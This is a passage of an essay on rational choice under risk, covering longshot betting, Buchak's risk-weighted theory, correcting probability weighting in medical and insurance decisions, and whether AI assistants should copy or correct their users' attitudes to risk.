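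*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) raises a related worry that applies even to a single choice. It argues that people who violate expected utility have preferences that do not match their own estimates of what the options are worth. For example, Buchak's cautious worker estimates the start-up's utility at 4.01 but takes the job worth 4. Buchak can reply that an option's estimated average is not all that matters about it, so the worry mainly persuades those who already accept averages as the standard.

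### Which longshot bettors can defend their bets?

Ana is the easiest to defend because she knows the odds and maximizes expected utility, and the four premises do not restrict how much she may value $50. Savage pointed out that the theory does not require utility to bend downward.

Carla's choice is also rational given her beliefs. The axioms don't specify how often horses win, so we can find her error by checking the race records, but not by checking whether her choices satisfy the axioms.

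Dev cannot use Buchak's defense, because he has no special attitude toward risk. He wants the highest average return, and he chose badly by that standard because he failed to work out which bet provides it.

Whether Ben's longshot bets are rational depends on how he weights chances and how often he bets. If he weights each possible prize separately, he will sometimes pay for a dominated ticket, which none of these arguments can justify. If his weights depend on rank, an occasional longshot is defensible, provided he keeps to his plans or plans for the possibility that he will change his mind. Backing longshots every week is defensible only if he would still want the bets after seeing their combined odds of gains and losses.

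## Should an AI inherit a person's probability weighting or correct it?

The designer of an AI system that acts for someone has to decide whether the system should inherit that person's probability weighting, which means acting on it as found, or correct it, which means removing it before acting. Knowing whether a longshot bet is rational does not settle whether the system should place it. People are free to do foolish things with their own money, and they may want an assistant that helps them do so. But an assistant is not much help if it can detect a mistake and carries it out anyway.

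Language models already have attitudes to risk, and these shape their advice even if designers never decide whether an AI should inherit or correct a person's probability weighting. All 29 models that Fish and colleagues scored leaned toward caution when they gave advice on gambles with large prizes, so someone who relies on one of them gets that caution by default.

### Copying the user or setting a standard

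Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two kinds of AI agent. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is built to get good results, so its developer sets or tightly limits the tool's attitude to risk. Users choose among these tools by their track records.

Retirement funds work like off-the-shelf tools. A table from the broker Charles Schwab shows that $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14 percent, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44 percent. Customers pick a portfolio, but experts decide which ones to offer, and none of those is all stocks or all bonds.

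The choice between a proxy and a tool depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose an adviser makes a bet that could wipe out a cautious client's retirement savings, and the bet pays off. She has lost nothing if her caution was only a way of making sure she had money, but if she objects to the risk itself, the adviser has deprived her of something she values. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that the second view of caution favors copying the user. Copying also makes sense when an assistant acts in someone's name, because it misrepresents them if it books meetings and sends emails far more boldly than they would.

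A proxy can copy a user's mistakes along with their attitudes. In its purest form, it tries to predict what the user would do in each situation, so a perfect copy of Carla would share her false belief about the 49/1 horse and back it too. Yet people often want an assistant because it knows things they don't.

A tool has the opposite problem if its developer sets it to maximize the average return. It will rule out all of Ben's longshots, even though wanting them can be rational under Buchak's theory. A menu like Schwab's, which runs from cautious to bold, may not help Ben either. Someone with the usual weighting curve overpays for both lottery tickets and insurance, and no single point on that scale matches both behaviors.

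Clatterbuck and colleagues list five designs that fall between a pure proxy and a tool with one fixed attitude to risk. One is a proxy with guardrails, which copies its user's attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable. A self-driving car, for example, should not imitate an owner who drives 30 miles per hour over the limit. Another design starts with a default attitude and adjusts it partway toward the user's. These designs determine how closely a system follows a person's attitude, but the designer still has to know whether a given choice reflects an attitude at all. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge in a note that risk weighting is hard to distinguish from simple errors in reasoning about probability.

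### Correcting beliefs and keeping tastes

A more limited correction replaces a person's false beliefs with accurate probabilities and leaves their tastes alone. Carla's assistant would use the horse's real 1 percent chance and stop backing it, while Ana's and Ben's would keep betting. This is the easiest correction to defend because it serves a goal the person already has. Sunstein (2024) says many nudges aim mainly to make people better off "as judged by themselves." Carla wants to make money, so by her own standard she is better off without the bet.

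The assistant has to identify a belief before it can correct it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes the economists Kőszegi and Rabin's method for inferring a person's beliefs from choices between gambles, then working out what the person would have chosen if those beliefs had been correct. The method assumes only that people prefer more money to less and a better chance of a prize to a worse one.

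For example, an assistant could let Carla choose between $50 if the horse wins and $50 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 2 of which are red. If she picks the horse, she apparently thinks its chance is above 2 percent. The prizes are equal, so the curvature of her utility makes no difference. Probability weighting makes no difference either, as long as she gives a larger chance a larger weight. This inference could still be wrong if she enjoys backing horses more than drawing balls, or if she dislikes bets with unknown odds.

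Betting and insurance records rarely contain such comparisons. Without them, a system that treated every distortion as a false belief would stop Ben's bets as well. Correcting beliefs also wouldn't help Dev, who already knows the horse's chance. To help him, the assistant would have to correct his weighting.

### A patient who accepts a 10 percent risk of death

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, propose a full correction. They write for decision analysts, who measure what a client values and then calculate the client's best option, usually assuming expected utility at both steps. Bleichrodt and colleagues still use expected utility to calculate the best option, but they use prospect theory to interpret the client's answers and remove the effects of probability weighting and loss aversion. They recommend this when the analyst cannot correct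 the biases in interactive sessions with the client. Infante and colleagues illustrate this situation with an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments.

Suppose this patient has chronic pain and said in the survey that living with it was exactly as good as an operation with a 90 percent chance of full health and a 10 percent chance of death. Health economists call this kind of question a standard gamble. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, then under expected utility theory, life with the pain has a utility of 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0, or 0.90.

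But the patient may have weighted the chances. Tversky and Kahneman's formula, with γ = 0.61, gives a 90 percent chance a weight of

0.9^0.61 / (0.9^0.61 + 0.1^0.61)^(1/0.61) = 0.71.

In that case, the operation seemed worth only 0.71 to the patient, and so life with the pain is worth 0.71 as well.

Now suppose the only available operation has an 80 percent chance of full health and a 20 percent chance of death. If the patient's weighting is a taste, the physician should apply it to this operation too, which gives the 80 percent chance a weight of 0.61.

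| What explains the survey answer | Value of life with the pain | Value of the available operation | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility without weighting | 0.90 | 0.80 | Live with the pain |
| Weighting as a taste | 0.71 | 0.61 | Live with the pain |
| Weighting as an error | 0.71 | 0.80 | Operate |

The full correction reverses the decision. The patient's survey answer put the highest acceptable risk of death at 10 percent, and the physician would now impose a risk of 20 percent. That might be right if the answer was a mistake. For instance, a patient who believed the chance of survival was 71 percent, not the stated 90 percent, would also do better with the operation if the surgeon's figures are correct. But a physician who operates for this reason is overruling the patient's answer to almost the same question.

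The correction is much easier to defend when the decision involves no risk. Suppose the patient must choose between living 10 years with the pain and taking a drug that removes it but leaves only 8 years to live. If each year counts equally, the 8 healthy years are worth 8, and the 10 years with pain are worth 9 at the uncorrected utility of 0.90 or 7.1 at the corrected utility of 0.71. If the patient weighted the chances in the survey, whether from taste or by mistake, the drug is the better choice. The survey answer combined the patient's feelings about pain with their feelings about gambling, and only their feelings about pain are relevant to this choice.

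### When the correction is wrong

The figure of 0.71 depends on a formula and on a number that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from choices about money. Prelec's formula at an α of 0.65 gives 0.79 instead, which leaves the operation barely ahead. Allowing for loss aversion moves the figure the other way. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, assume that patients facing a standard gamble see full health as a gain from their present state and death as a loss. The utility of the present state is then

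w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)),

where p is the chance of full health, w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, and λ is how many times as much a loss counts as an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, including λ = 2.25, give 0.65.

These are typical values, but studies find that individuals vary widely. With Tversky and Kahneman's formula and no loss aversion, a patient with a γ above about 0.73 would be better off without the operation, even if all their weighting was a mistake.

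If the physician operates on a patient who does not weight chances, the patient gives up a life worth 0.90 for an operation worth 0.80, a loss of 0.10. If the physician declines to operate on a patient who weights chances by mistake, the patient keeps a life worth 0.71 instead of getting an operation worth 0.80, a loss of 0.09. If these are the only two possibilities, the physician should operate only when at least 53 percent confident that the patient made the mistake. Experiments conflict on whether weighting is an error, so they do not justify that much confidence about a particular patient.

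There is better evidence that the correction improves measurement. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) measured probability weighting, loss aversion and the utility of life years for each of 99 students. The students valued three health states by the standard gamble and by the time trade-off, which asks how many years in full health are as good as a longer period in worse health. The two methods gave different values, but the differences disappeared after the correction.

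However, two methods can agree on a wrong value, and Lipman and colleagues call for more validation. They also do not claim that loss aversion is irrational. Even the average pattern in health is uncertain. Lipman and colleagues found that the utility of lost life years bends upward, whereas *Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013) reports that utility bends downward for losses.

### Is there a true preference to recover?

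Infante and colleagues object to the idea behind the full correction, which they call preference purification. In their view, it treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell, so that removing the shell's errors would reveal what the agent wants. They question whether people who weight known odds are making an error at all. A patient who has just heard that the risk of death is 10 percent will say that it is 10 percent. The patient may choose as if the risk were larger, but this would show a mistaken calculation only if people chose by calculating expected utility, and they generally don't.

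Infante and colleagues also doubt that better reasoning would always produce a definite preference. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. If Joe had perfect knowledge, attention, intelligence and self-control but still had no decisive reason to prefer either, he could keep choosing the more prominent one without reasoning badly.

They make the same point about Savage's second thoughts on the Allais gambles. His reasoning was a sensible way to make up his mind, but it doesn't show that he already had the preference he ended up with.

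This objection is strong against correcting Ben but weaker against correcting Dev. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy the same energy on a more expensive tariff have made a mistake, because price ranks the tariffs objectively. Dev wants the highest average return, which ranks bets just as objectively. An assistant that knows this is his goal can correct his arithmetic without assuming a hidden self.

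One reply in defense of purification comes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who treats preferences as judgments about which option is better overall, and judgments can be wrong. Infante and colleagues answer that, even on Hausman's account, sound reasoning may leave some options unranked. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden later acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticize.

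*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together, and argues that structural rationality can make sense of purification without an inner rational agent. This answers the complaint about psychology, but there is often more than one way to make a person's attitudes fit together, as with the Allais choices.

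The most practical reply is that somebody has to decide for the unconscious patient. According to Infante and colleagues, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker concede that the existence of true preferences is controversial, but see no better assumption when a decision has to rest on poor data. Infante and colleagues accept that a physician may use the method to make inconsistent answers fit a decision model, which they call regularization, without claiming to have discovered what the patient really wanted. An AI system could likewise tell a patient that an operation has the higher expected utility under certain assumptions, but it should not say that the patient secretly prefers the operation.

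### One user's risk and the system's risk

An AI system may make the same kind of decision for thousands of people, which gives its designer another reason to depart from any one user's attitude to risk. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma imagines a rescue center that can send its team to either of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma considers that neither irrational nor immoral.

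But suppose a designer has to set a rule for 100 independent cases. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the risk saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5 percent. Insisting on the safe option seems unreasonable here.

The same thing happens with a self-driving car that must either stay in its lane, with a 0.3 percent chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1 percent chance of killing two. A driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in the lane would kill about 300 people. Changing lanes would kill about 200, with only a 0.7 percent chance of killing more than 250.

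Thoma concludes that a designer must first decide whose decision the system is making. A system that acts for individual users should be able to reflect their aversion to risk, while one that acts for those who control many such systems, such as designers or regulators, should be risk-neutral in each case. But systems that copy cautious users will almost certainly produce worse total outcomes, and risk-neutral systems will make choices that their users would reject and may still feel responsible for.

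This argument applies best when the total is what matters, as with lives saved by a public service, and is less persuasive when people risk their own money. Suppose that 100,000 people each bet a dollar on a different 49/1 horse with a 1 percent chance of winning. About 1,000 of them will collect $50, so the operator of a betting app can predict quite accurately that the group will lose about $50,000. But the winners don't share their money with the losers, so each person still faces the gamble that Ben wanted. Thoma points out that imposing a choice on people is paternalistic only if the choice was properly theirs. A one-dollar bet is more clearly a person's own choice than a lane change that could kill someone else.

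The argument also depends on the cases being independent. If every car uses the same wrong estimate of the chance of a crash, the errors will not cancel over 100,000 lane changes. A designer who makes a system risk-neutral to get the best total outcome therefore needs more confidence in its probability estimates than one driver would.

### What a betting app can do

Designers can learn a lot without first working out why people bet on longshots. If a user asks a betting app to back the 49/1 horse, the app could state the horse's chance of winning and the average return on the bet, then ask whether the user still wants it. Carla should change her mind when she sees the chance of winning, and Dev when he sees the average return, while Ana and Ben would confirm.

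Real users may also respond to the wording. "You will probably lose" and "you could win $49" describe the same bet but could push people in different directions. Sunstein similarly asks whether a nudge's success depends on how people judge it before the nudge or after it. The app could ask again on another day with different wording, and treat the choice as considered only if the answer stays the same.

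If the answer keeps changing, the designer faces a choice that *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies as central to the academic debate. Some approaches infer what people really want by assuming that it does not depend on context, and others by relying on consumer sovereignty. For small bets, the simplest course is to let the user decide each time.

Ana and Ben both want this bet, so the app can place it without telling which of them a user is like. It has to tell them apart when it chooses among bets with several prizes, and it could do so by offering the user something like Eve's choice between a coin toss and a sure amount.

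The app should also store what users believe separately from what they value. For Carla, it would record that she thinks the horse has a 2.5 percent chance, that the true figure is 1 percent, and that she wants to make money. If it recorded only that she likes longshots, it might keep recommending them after she had learned the real odds. If a user's reasons are still unclear, the app should record that they are unclear instead of the designer's best guess.

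Some actions help a bettor whatever the reason for the bet. If one bookmaker offers 49/1 on the horse and another offers 55/1, all four bettors are better off with the second. The app can therefore safely find better odds for a bet that the user has already chosen. But raising the stake or suggesting more longshots would benefit Ana and Ben at most. A company that takes a share of every bet has little financial reason to treat these actions differently, since it earns less when Carla stops betting.

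### Buying insurance

The household described earlier would pay up to $55 a year to lower its deductible by $500, although this saves it only $25 on average. An assistant can use these two figures to decide when it can act without asking.

The assistant should buy the lower deductible if it costs less than $25 and refuse it if it costs more than $55, whatever the reason for the household's behavior. Between those prices, the right choice depends on the reason. At $40, the lower deductible is worth buying for a household that dislikes large losses or whose probability weighting reflects its preferences, but not for one that misjudges the odds or the value of the policy.

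The assistant could then tell the household that its chance of a claim is about 5 percent, and that over 20 years the lower deductible would cost an extra $800 and save $500 on average, with about a 26 percent chance of coming out ahead. If the household still wants the lower deductible, the assistant has a good reason to buy it. The assistant should also show the one-year figures, because a household that could not easily find an extra $500 after an accident has a reason to care about a single bad year.

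If the household doesn't answer, the assistant can compare the cost of each mistake. At a price of $30, buying the lower deductible wastes $5 a year on average if the household only misjudged its risk. If the household's weighting of chances is a taste, not buying it loses the household $25 in value. At $50 these figures are reversed, and at $40 they are equal. So if the assistant thinks a taste and an error are equally likely, it should buy below $40 and refuse above it.

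For people whose risk attitudes are unknown, Buchak instead proposes adopting the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. This rule would favor the lower deductible in more of the disputed range. At the track, it would favor refusing the longshot, so a system following it would treat the two halves of the usual weighting curve differently.

### Deciding about treatment

Explanations of the survey answer also disagree about some operations for the patient with chronic pain. With Tversky and Kahneman's formula and no loss aversion, the physician should operate under every explanation if the chance of full health is above 90 percent, and under none if it is below 71 percent. Between those figures, the physician should operate only if the patient's weighting was an error. Allowing for loss aversion would lower the 71 percent figure to 65 percent.

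If the patient is awake, a physician, or an AI system helping one, doesn't need to infer the answer from a survey. They can state the 20 percent risk of death, describe it as 20 deaths among 100 such patients, and ask whether the patient wants this operation. The case for full correction is weakest here, since Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend it only when interactive sessions are not possible, and an AI assistant can usually hold such a session easily.

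Surveys that ask people to compare two gambles, rather than a gamble with a sure outcome, would also reduce the need for correction. Bleichrodt and colleagues (2007) compared five ways of measuring the utility of health states. When people compared a gamble with a sure outcome, expected utility gave inconsistent results, and prospect theory reduced the inconsistency. When people compared two gambles, expected utility did no worse than prospect theory.

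For example, a survey could offer a 35 percent chance of living with the pain and ask what chance of full health would be equally good, with death as the alternative in both gambles. If the patient answers 28 percent, then under expected utility, life with the pain is worth 0.28/0.35, or 0.80. These gambles are harder to imagine because death is the most likely result of both, but the answers depend less on a formula for removing the bias.

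When an unconscious patient has left only a standard gamble answer, the physician's better policy in the disputed range is to follow the stated limit rather than overrule it, unless there is separate evidence that this patient misunderstood the odds or would have changed the answer after an explanation. Future surveys could collect that evidence by explaining, after each standard gamble, what the answer implies for a real operation, letting the patient revise it, and asking whether a physician may later correct it for probability weighting.
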